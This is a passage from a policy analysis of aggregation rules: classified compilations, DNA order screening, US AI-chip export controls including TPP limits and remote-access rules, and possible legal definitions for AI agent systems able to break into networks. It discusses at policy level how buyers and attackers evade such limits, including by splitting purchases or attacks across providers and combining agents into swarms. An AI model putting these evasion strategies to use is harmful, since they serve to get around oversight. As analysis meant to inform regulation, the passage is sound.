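Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, allows US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. A document can therefore be classified even if every paragraph in it is marked "unclassified".

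The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. An official who puts the three items in one file has to protect the file, but the order doesn't stop a journalist from finding the same facts on public websites. Even a successful ban on one compilation does little if other people can find the same pieces. In 1979 the government used a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that relied heavily on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

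Government lawyers use a broader version of the argument, the mosaic theory, to refuse requests for records. They argue that an adversary could combine an apparently harmless fact with others to learn something sensitive. In 2003 a federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning when it let the Department of Justice withhold the names of people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, David Pozen (2005) considers the theory basically valid but objects that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can disprove. Officials don't know which pieces an adversary already has, so they can describe almost any fact as the missing one. The argument has no clear limit because it has no threshold, period or visible total. The executive order's test is stricter because officials must examine a particular compilation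 and identify what it reveals.

If an AI law let officials restrict any component that might contribute to a dangerous system, they could restrict even a calculator. The law could limit this power by requiring them to demonstrate a specific combination that produces the dangerous capability, and to show that the component adds to that capability.

### DNA orders divided among suppliers

Companies that make synthetic DNA generally see only their own orders, so when a customer splits a purchase among several suppliers, perhaps nobody sees all of it.

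Governments have concentrated on getting each supplier to check its own orders. A 2024 White House framework called for federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal statute required every supplier to screen. The European Commission had proposed a screening duty for the EU in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025.

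Screening by each supplier doesn't add up a customer's orders across suppliers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to this by proposing a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Honest customers have reason to worry about sharing, since their orders can reveal unpublished research or a product in development. A neutral organisation could hold the records and keep them from competitors, but its job would be harder than the medicine register's because somebody would have to judge what a set of orders means.

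## Hardware controls that add up processors

Computer chips are easier to add up than DNA orders, because every chip has a known top speed. An official can multiply that speed by the number of chips and compare the total with a limit. The United States now does this to restrict how much computing power companies from China and some other countries can buy or rent. Its earlier controls on supercomputers set a speed limit for each machine, and they became much less effective once buyers could join many small machines together.

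### A speed limit for supercomputers

In the 1990s US officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence for machines above a set limit. The rule was fairly simple at first. The world had only a few supercomputers, and American companies had made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). But officials soon had to raise the limit, then raise it again.

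| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for military users | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and some others |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300, or 6,500 for military users | The same group |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | The same group |
| January 2001 (announced) | 85,000 | The same group |
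| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | The same group |

The last limit was almost a thousand times the first. Officials usually explained increases by pointing out that buyers could get similar machines elsewhere. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium, a single chip that ran at 6,500 MTOPS, or 33 times the 1992 limit for a whole computer.

Enforcement was difficult too. After the United States refused to approve computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules and installed them at a nuclear weapons centre. Getting them moved to a commercial site took two years of negotiations. Congress then required officials to check machines above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to countries such as China. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled.

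### Ordinary computers joined into clusters

A cluster is a group of independent computers that software and a network join into one system. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Thirty-two computers running at 6,000 MTOPS would add up to 192,000 MTOPS, just over the limit, although each one was far below it.

A cluster delivers less than that total because its computers lose time waiting for one another's results. Clusters work best on problems that divide into nearly independent parts. Still, a House committee reported in 1999 that users in China were clustering lower-end machines to get more computing power. It recommended testing computers for their usefulness in clusters before allowing their export.

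*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, had warned the government about this some years earlier. It concluded that officials could not effectively control some computers at all. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the study argued that controlling machines below a lower limit of 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become less and less effective, and damage the credibility of export controls in general. The study also predicted that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, which the Bureau of Export Administration later confirmed.

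A follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), set three conditions for effective controls:

- some important national security problems can't be solved well without high-performance computers
- countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems
- the computers have features that make control possible

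The study found that hardware controls were still viable, though much weaker than before. Many applications mattered to national security, but few clearly met all three conditions. Officials' ability to control a machine depended partly on how much its owner needed the manufacturer's support and how easily the owner could expand it. For example, a supercomputer that needs the manufacturer's engineers is easier to track than a room of office machines bought by mail order.

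In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls, since no meaningful standard existed, but a statute required him to keep them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, Cocom's successor, approved a different measure, weighted teraflops, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. It gave extra weight to the vector processors common in supercomputers, which made it better at telling a supercomputer from a large server. It did not add up computers joined only by an ordinary network, so it did not solve the cluster problem.

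### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

When BIS began to control AI chips in October 2022, it tried to take clusters into account. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This was sensible because training a large model takes many chips that constantly share results.

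Nvidia responded with the A800 and then the H800, which it could legally sell to China. Both kept the computing speed of its leading chips but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, partly by writing software that made better use of the slower links and so compensated for some of the speed the rule withheld.

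In October 2023 BIS dropped the data exchange test and adopted total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula for TPP includes a 2 because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 494.5 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length puts both speeds on the same scale. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest value.

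TPP alone would have an obvious gap, since a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several weaker ones. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuits in square millimetres. As Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sets out the limits, the strictest category covers a chip with either:

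- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each would have a TPP of only 3,956 but the same density, so it would stay in the strictest category. A tenth of the design would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall outside it. The density test thus makes dividing a chip less useful, because a buyer would have to connect ten times as many parts.

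Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. A second, less strict category starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2, so the H20 was just below both limits. Nvidia's customers lost much more processing power in this redesign than in the previous one, since the H20 had only 15% of the H200's TPP. But it read data from memory faster than the H100, the leading chip of the previous year, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when people run a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all.

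### Allowances for a buyer, a country and a market

Before January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly considered what each chip could do. In a rule issued that month, better known for its control on model weights, it also considered how many chips a buyer already had. BIS officials argued that even friendly countries posed some risk of diversion, and that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

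Under one exception, a company outside both China and the most trusted countries could receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year without a licence. The rule also capped the total for each country and set a much higher cap for companies that passed a security review.

| Limit in the January 2025 rule | TPP | About how many H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Group of shipments an exporter must report | More than 3,200,000 | 200 |
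| Yearly allowance for one recipient | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Total for most countries, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One security-reviewed company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The yearly allowance was well designed in one respect, because it added up a buyer's purchases from every exporter. Unlike a bank customer, who can deposit $9,000 at each of three banks, a buyer couldn't get 1,700 chips from each of three sellers. Before each shipment, the buyer had to certify that it would stay within its allowance, and the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days after shipping. A buyer could still lie to all three sellers, but BIS would then have three certificates to compare.

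Buyers could still split a purchase in other ways. Because the allowance was yearly, a company could buy 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January. A group with two subsidiaries might also have claimed two allowances. The rule expressly counted parents and subsidiaries together for security-reviewed companies, but its definition for the yearly allowance mentioned only the chips' owner.

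BIS set a rising limit for reviewed companies to avoid the repeated, unplanned increases of the 1990s. It published the figures for three years in advance, and tried to keep them about 12 months behind the size of cluster that the most advanced models would need. Nobody found out whether the forecast was accurate, because companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025 and BIS gave up the rule that month.

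In January 2026, the US government agreed to consider licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It names AMD's MI325X as another example, with a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

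For each such product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of that sent to customers in the United States since sales began. If Americans had bought 400,000 H200s, up to 200,000 could go to China. As American buyers move to newer chips, the H200's American total will grow more slowly, and so will the amount China can have. The cap protects the American lead, and separate conditions protect American buyers from delays, but neither limits the size of a cluster, so officials could in principle license all 200,000 chips for one data centre.

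Exporters must also have an independent American laboratory test a sample from each shipment. This is a useful check on the total TPP, which depends on an accurate figure for each chip.

### Renting instead of buying

These limits all applied to shipments of chips. A Chinese company could instead rent chips in another country, such as Malaysia, and use them over the internet, even if the same chips would have needed a licence to enter China. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud services, discussed earlier, allowed this, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

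The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026 with section 744.24 of the export regulations, an end-use clause that considers both purpose and quantity. According to the opening of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence when it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Access through a reseller also counts.

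"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit allows at most 758 of them. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit allows only 333. Because officials add up TPP instead of counting chips, they don't have to rewrite the rule each time a faster product comes out.

The limit is low enough to cover serious training clusters. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about 32.4 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. But TPP measures speed, not total work, and section 744.24 sets no limit on time, so a patient customer could train a capable model without crossing the limit. At the same efficiency, 758 H200s could repeat DeepSeek's training run in about five months instead of two. Training the model in the running example would take them about ten months at the speed assumed earlier.

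Three other features make section 744.24 harder to avoid than a simple sales limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes them:

- **Later changes of use.** A data centre that bought its chips to serve German companies needs a licence if it later starts to provide more than the limit to Chinese ones, and so does a later owner who had no part in the original sale.
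- **No minimum American content.** US export rules often stop applying to a foreign product when controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Under this section, a controlled chip still counts after someone builds it into a foreign server.
- **Linked sites.** Officials add up the chips in separate data centres that work as one.

The rule on changes of use corrects a common weakness of export controls, which usually depend on a customer's plans at the time of sale. A law on agent systems would need a similar rule, since an assembler can also make a harmless system dangerous long after getting the parts.

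### When two data centres count as one

Section 744.24 treats data centres as linked if a network lets them pool their resources, spread work among themselves and copy each other's data, so that they operate as one. The definition sets no distance limit, so it avoids the problem with the EPA's rule on adjacent factories. Such links are an ordinary commercial product. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a system that joins two sites 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as a single cluster.

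Suppose a company rents 500 H200s to Chinese customers at each of two sites. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which does not exceed the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the company needs a licence. It could disconnect them, but the cluster would then be less useful for training one large model, so the rule would have achieved something even without a licence application.

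The definition is harder to apply to sites that are only partly linked. Two sites might share a queue of jobs but keep separate data, or copy data as a backup without sharing any work. Since the definition joins its elements with "and", an operator could argue that both arrangements fall outside it. A customer could rent 700 chips from each of two unrelated companies and write its own software to coordinate them. Neither company might know that the other was involved, and it is doubtful that their data centres would count as linked.

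It is also unclear whose computing power officials should add up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H200s from one data centre, the total is 15.8 million TPP, but no company has more than 1.6 million. Adding up all ten would prevent a large user from avoiding a licence by renting through several small companies, but a small customer's rental could then need a licence because of what unrelated companies had rented.

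The law firm Morrison Foerster says the threshold and the method of aggregation are key issues that companies should consider commenting on. It advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS might count the chips at those sites together, and whether to separate the chips that serve Chinese companies from the rest. The firm's clients have an interest in a narrow definition, but operators do need to know what to count before they can comply. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

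### What sellers and data centres can know

As in other US end-use clauses, an exporter needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. BIS expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to check their customers' direct and indirect owners. This is hard for a chip manufacturer, which may be as far removed from the final user as the makers of the chips in Russian weapons were.

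The data centre's operator is better placed because it can see how many chips each account uses, but the relevant facts may still be split among several companies. Suppose two resellers each rent 400 H200s in the same building for Chinese clients. Together they exceed the limit, but neither reseller knows about the other, and the operator may know only the resellers' names. It would have to ask both resellers where their clients' parent companies are and rely on their answers.

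As in other catch-all clauses, the knowledge requirement protects honest sellers but can also reward those who ask few questions. Because the rule also covers later changes of use, a data centre that learns of the actual use after six months can no longer claim its initial ignorance as a defence.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, which seems fair because BIS had told companies for years that renting out computing capacity was outside its rules.

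### Smuggling and remote use

Officials can add up only the chips they know about. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, seven times the number section 744.24 allows. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. The estimate shows that smuggling is a serious problem, but its range is too wide to establish whether any particular limit works.

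BIS has responded by relying less on totals where it suspects diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send even one advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent and the exporter meets reporting requirements. This rule is easier to enforce than one based on a total, but it also burdens honest buyers in those countries.

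Using chips remotely required no smuggling because it was generally lawful. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department wanted to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) likewise describes the purpose as preventing companies from getting around the controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the government's new official term for AI.) A large rented cluster is harder to hide than a crate of chips because it uses a lot of electricity and someone has to bill the customer, but the true customer may be no easier to identify.

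### What stays outside the total

Section 744.24 counts only chips on the control list. The H20 is just below the listed limits, so 10,000 of them in a foreign data centre would apparently not count at all, although their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be 23.7 million. Clusters have posed this problem before. The buyer would need more space, electricity and networking than with H200s, but could still build a system with nearly twice the computing power that the rule treats as significant.

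Chips that never leave the United States also appear to be outside the total, even if a Chinese company rents them, because the section applies to exports and transfers abroad. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt, though they can run on the same chips as a language model. A company that rents 2,000 H200s to recommend videos and later uses them to train a model loses the exemption, but someone has to notice the change in use.

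The last of the three conditions in the 1998 study is easier to meet for today's leading chips than it was for the computers of the 1990s. Very few companies can design or make chips like the H200, and nobody can build one from mail-order parts. Whether the first condition is met depends on the task. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a limit on large clusters can slow it down considerably, but running a finished model takes far fewer.

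The assembler in the running example might rent one server with eight H200s, which has a TPP of 126,592, about 1% of the limit. Section 744.24 wouldn't apply to an assembler from Canada or France even if it rented a hundred of these servers. Officials could lower the limit to the TPP of one server and extend it to every country, but they would then have to examine a vast number of ordinary businesses that rent the same machine.

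## The older techniques applied to an AI agent system

A chip limit low enough to cover one rented server would burden too many ordinary businesses, but a legislature could borrow from the other older rules. The table turns each technique into a short definition. The first four definitions concern breaking into computer networks, the danger in the running example, and the last sets only a limit on computing power.

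| Technique | Candidate definition |
|---|---|
| Controlled list | A person needs a licence to supply a scaffold or tool specially designed to let an AI model break into networks without human approval of each step. Software that already does the same job in ordinary products is exempt. |
| Catch-all | A supplier of any model, scaffold, tool or computing power needs a licence if it knows or has grounds to suspect that the customer will use it, even in part, to break into networks, or if officials have told it so. |
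| General purpose criterion | Nobody may make, hold or use an AI system that can break into networks, or a component intended for one, except for permitted purposes such as defence, research and teaching. The system's type and scale must fit the purpose. Holders of models and tools named in a schedule must declare them. |
| Readily assembled | A person needs a licence to possess or control a set of components that an unskilled user could turn into a network attack system within an hour. |
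| Summed compute | An operator needs a licence if the training compute of all the models in its system, plus the compute that ran them in the past year, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Linked operators count as one. |

For the last definition, operators are linked if one controls the other or a third person controls both. An Illinois General Assembly bill on frontier AI uses this test to define a company's affiliates.

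### Results in four cases

The assembler has the 8×10^24 FLOP model, a simple scaffold that could run any task, a public scanner and one rented server with eight H200s. Suppose the assembler plans to break into 500 strangers' networks and has told nobody.

In the second case, 60 students in a university security course use the same model, scaffold and scanner to attack a practice network that the university owns.

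In the third case, a company runs a coding agent on its own servers for thousands of customers. The company trained the underlying model with 3×10^25 FLOP, and the agent could carry out an intrusion if a customer bypassed its safeguards.

The last is a swarm of 40 agents with 40 different owners. Each agent runs a small model trained with 3×10^23 FLOP and sells one service, such as scanning or writing code. Together they can break into a network, but none can do it alone.

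A good definition would cover the assembler and anyone who used the swarm for an attack, but not the course. It would probably also put some duties on the hosted service.

| Definition | Assembler | University course | Hosted service | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled list | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Catch-all | Applies only if a supplier suspects the plan | Not covered | Applies to customers the company suspects | Applies only to owners who suspect the plan |
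| General purpose criterion | Covered | Permitted, perhaps with a declaration | Permitted, but customers who misuse it are covered | Covers the attacker but not innocent owners |
| Readily assembled | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Summed compute | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

### The same software in a classroom

The controlled list fails because the assembler's software is ordinary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the vast majority of agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools. A list entry broad enough to cover the assembler's software would therefore also cover an agent that processes refunds.

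An agent may be dangerous because of a permission that no list of software would include. In an example from *Mind The Gap*, someone uses LangChain, a popular programming library, to run an open-weight model in a loop and gives it permission to write to a customer database. That permission changes what the system can do, even though thousands of other programmers use the same library.

A list would work better for components that few people hold. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "asset gain" for the improvement that comes from restricted resources, such as classified data and undisclosed software flaws. A government could list a collection of undisclosed flaws without burdening many people, but that would not cover the assembler's scanner, which checks for flaws already in a public catalogue.

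The "readily assembled" test covers the assembler and all 60 students, but it would also cover many defenders. Goemans and colleagues describe Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown flaw. Its makers wanted to find flaws so that people could fix them. The test does not account for this purpose unless the legislature adds an exception for good purposes, which would make the test similar to the general purpose criterion.

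### Purposes that nobody declares

The general purpose criterion works best of the five. It distinguishes the assembler from a lecturer with identical files, and it applies before any intrusion. But officials must first learn that the assembler exists, and then prove what the assembler plans to do.

In chemical law, an implausibly large quantity can be evidence of a bad purpose. The number of copies of a program isn't useful evidence of purpose, because a class may normally use 60 copies of a scanner and a criminal needs only one. The targets are better evidence. The lecturer's students scan machines that the university owns, while the assembler scans 500 networks whose owners never agreed to a test. A security firm may also scan 500 networks, but it should have contracts with the owners that authorize the scans.

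The schedules would help less with AI than they do with chemicals. The university would declare its software and the assembler would not, so the register would list honest users. It would still have some value, because it is easier to prove that someone has an undeclared copy than that they have a plan. But if the scheduled model were popular, thousands of people who had never heard of the rule would also have undeclared copies.

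The catch-all has a more basic problem because it regulates suppliers, and the assembler's suppliers suspect nothing. It works better for the hosted service, whose staff can read a suspicious request. But the harder the hosting company looks for misuse, the more customers it will have to refuse or seek a licence for. That gives it a reason not to look, so the legislature would need to require some checking.

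### What happens when compute is added up

Adding inference compute to the training total would do little to cover the assembler. If each of the eight chips sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, running the model for a full year adds about 1×10^23 FLOP, which raises the total from 8×10^24 to 8.1×10^24. At that rate, the assembler would take about 20 years to reach the threshold.

A legislature could give inference more weight, but the university course would then cross the threshold before the assembler. Suppose each operation spent running a model counts as 20, and every student has a server like the assembler's running continuously. The assembler would cross the threshold after about 362 days, and the university after six days. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting only the inference beyond the normal amount, which is more sensible than a flat weight but still wouldn't distinguish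 a long attack from a long classroom exercise.

The training of its model alone puts the hosted service over the threshold, before it serves any customers. In that case the definition adds little to the EU's existing rule.

### Forty owners and no single operator

Training the swarm's models took a total of 40 × 3×10^23 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the threshold. But the owners have no corporate connection, so nobody adds the figures together. A legislature could instead treat operators as linked whenever their agents work together, much as section 744.24 treats linked data centres. The swarm would then need a licence, but so would 40 agents that book flights and hotels together.

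Rules based on knowledge or purpose work only if someone has the relevant knowledge or purpose. If one customer hires the agents for an attack, the general purpose criterion covers that customer. The agents' owners are innocent if each received what looked like a routine order. If the agents hired one another to pursue a vaguer goal, perhaps no person intended an intrusion.

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for signs that agents have combined, such as a stable group that exchanges unusually large amounts of information. They also suggest automatic limits on agents when a group's success rate suddenly jumps. This is the only approach here that looks directly for the swarm's shared ability. It depends on a market operator that can see the agents' transactions, so it would miss agents that deal with each other privately.

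### Limits of the analogies with chemicals and chips

Controls on chemicals and chips benefit from scarcity, because a drug maker uses up a precursor and a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Software isn't used up, and copies of it can run in many places at once. Goemans and colleagues point out that once somebody knows how to build a scaffold, that knowledge spreads freely, unlike a proprietary model. Seizing one copy therefore achieves very little, and a yearly allowance for scaffolds would make no sense.

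Precursor rules also rely on sellers, who can ask for identification or report a strange order, but open weights and free scaffolds may have no seller. Other companies see parts of what an assembler does, but usually not enough to recognise it.

| Participant | What it may see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download site | One download and an internet address | Everything the user does afterwards |
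| Cloud host | Payment, machine hours and where network traffic goes | Which model is running and why |
| Provider of a hosted model | Requests, answers and tool results sent back to the model | Work that the scaffold sends to other models |
| Owner of a target network | Signs of a scan or intrusion | Who built the system and from what |

A user can divide the work among providers so that each one learns less from what it sees. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among cloud companies with splitting cash deposits among banks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers might notice such a run from the volume of data and the addresses its computers contact, but considers this difficult unless providers share information. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet needed to synchronise only once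 every 38 minutes, and a developer could deliberately lengthen the interval.

Dividing an attack is even easier, because attacks on 500 separate networks don't need to be synchronised. The assembler could rent from five hosts and assign 100 targets to each.

One remedy is to pool what different authorities know. Gardhouse and colleagues propose starting with information already collected under the AI Act and holding it in the EU's AI Office or another central body. This would help with companies that have duties under the act, but the assembler's toolmaker and cloud host may never have reported anything. The AI Office is also small for the job, with 125 staff across all its work in late 2025.

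Physical monitoring has a similar limitation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity records could reveal small, hidden training sites. The smallest site it studies has 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, the lowest scale that anyone has proposed for regulation. Such a site draws about 20 times as much power as a typical household, so investigators could rule out homes and concentrate on commercial and industrial meters. The assembler uses only eight chips, in a commercial data centre where their power use looks normal.

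According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the critic Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that controlling it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This argument is persuasive for the assembler, who needs one ordinary server, but less so for leading models, whose developers still need thousands of scarce chips. Better methods for training over ordinary internet connections would strengthen Mueller's case.

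### Why SB 1047's clause needed a covered model

The California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to derivatives of covered models, including a copy "combined with other software". It also defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data. Connecting a scanner to a covered model would have met both descriptions.

The phrase "combined with other software" is too broad to define the bill's scope by itself, because nearly every model in use is combined with something, if only a chat window. The bill avoided regulating all of these combinations by requiring the original model to be a covered one, which meant exceeding high thresholds for compute and cost. It therefore relied entirely on the word "covered" to separate potentially dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

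Even if the system used a covered model, its assembler would have had no duties under the clause. The bill placed those duties on the "developer", meaning whoever first trained the model or fine-tuned it on a very large scale. It required the developer to write a safety protocol before training, including tests of derivatives and of the risks from later modifications. It also barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

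This was a reasonable way to make developers think about scaffolds and tools before release. If the assembler's model had been covered, its developer would have had to consider what people could do by combining it with a public scanner. The bill excluded harm from a combination, however, if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause it.

The bill also required some cloud companies to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. This requirement applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H200 chips at their highest speed, so a company renting out eight chips would not have had to identify its customers.

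A legislature could remove the word "covered" so that the clause applied to any combination that materially enables a critical harm. The clause would then cover the assembler's system if it were dangerous enough. But the developer of a small model would have to anticipate every combination, and the assembler might not know that the system qualified until after testing it.

### Proposals since the veto

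California's replacement law, SB 53, still mentions combinations. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, "deploying" a frontier model includes making it available to others for "combination with other software". The law therefore takes account of what users will do with a model, but again only if the model is above the compute threshold.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, takes the same approach. It ties catastrophic risk to an incident "involving the model" and excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

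The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. This is practical when the developer hosts the model, but the developer of an open-weight model has no way to do it to the assembler's copy.

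Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the broadest proposal. They would keep rules for models and add rules for systems, companies, cloud services and agents' dealings with each other. They also recommend making society more resilient to attacks. Google has an interest in sharing responsibility with companies that build on its models, though rules for cloud services would affect Google too.

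They make a good case for looking beyond the model, without exaggerating it. They say that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do, so a definition has to identify the few that do, but they have not written one. Their rules for systems would apply to those "built atop frontier models", which might exclude the assembler for the same reason that SB 1047 did. They also suggest that testers ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is a more promising idea. A law based on that question could count the scaffold, the tools and the token budget together.

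Britain has gone furthest in enacting a definition that doesn't depend on compute. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but section 72 was not in force at that date.

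This definition could cover a small open-weight model, a scaffold or the two together, provided someone has made or adapted them for that use. A general image generator doesn't qualify just because a criminal could misuse it. The approach is easier to apply to these images than to network attacks because almost nobody has a lawful reason to create them, while thousands of people attack networks with the owner's permission. A version for network attacks would need the word "unauthorised", and prosecutors would again have to prove what the maker intended.

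### Objections about privacy, speech and vague crimes

Any rule that depends on seeing how people use software threatens their privacy. To recognise the assembler's plan, a cloud host might have to examine the traffic of every customer, including journalists, doctors and the university's students. A rule could partly address this by starting with facts the host already needs for billing and security, and requiring a court order for the rest. SB 1047 let cloud companies accept corporate contact details instead of information about a named individual, but it also made them keep the internet addresses customers used, with the date and time of each access.

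That reply fails for software on a personal computer, because officials could find it in advance only by monitoring the computer. This is a good reason to make possession with intent a crime without creating a power to search for the software. Police would then act on a tip or a seized message and would miss some assemblers.

Freedom of expression matters most for the controlled list, because publishing a scaffold also supplies it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. In the United States, a legislature could therefore restrict some attack software, but would have trouble defending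 a licence requirement for every programmer who publishes a general-purpose loop. The general purpose criterion interferes less with expression, because it does not restrict publication for defence, research or teaching.

Criminal laws must also make clear what people may not do. "Within an hour" is hard to apply because a student can't know whether an unskilled stranger could finish the job in 50 minutes or 70, and the answer changes whenever coding models improve. "Linked" is even less clear, since an agent's owner may not know whom the agent has hired. Legislators could reduce the unfairness by punishing only people who knew the relevant facts, and by letting anyone in doubt ask for an official ruling first.

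The British offence deals with uncertainty differently. A person accused of possessing or supplying an image generator has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. That burden may be tolerable for software with almost no lawful use, but it would be much harsher for network tools, because the lecturer knows that the students' software can attack a network. The British act also has a defence for work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and a security course might qualify under a similar one. A legislature that copied the offence would do better to mention teaching and authorised testing expressly than to leave courts to decide whether the defence covers them.
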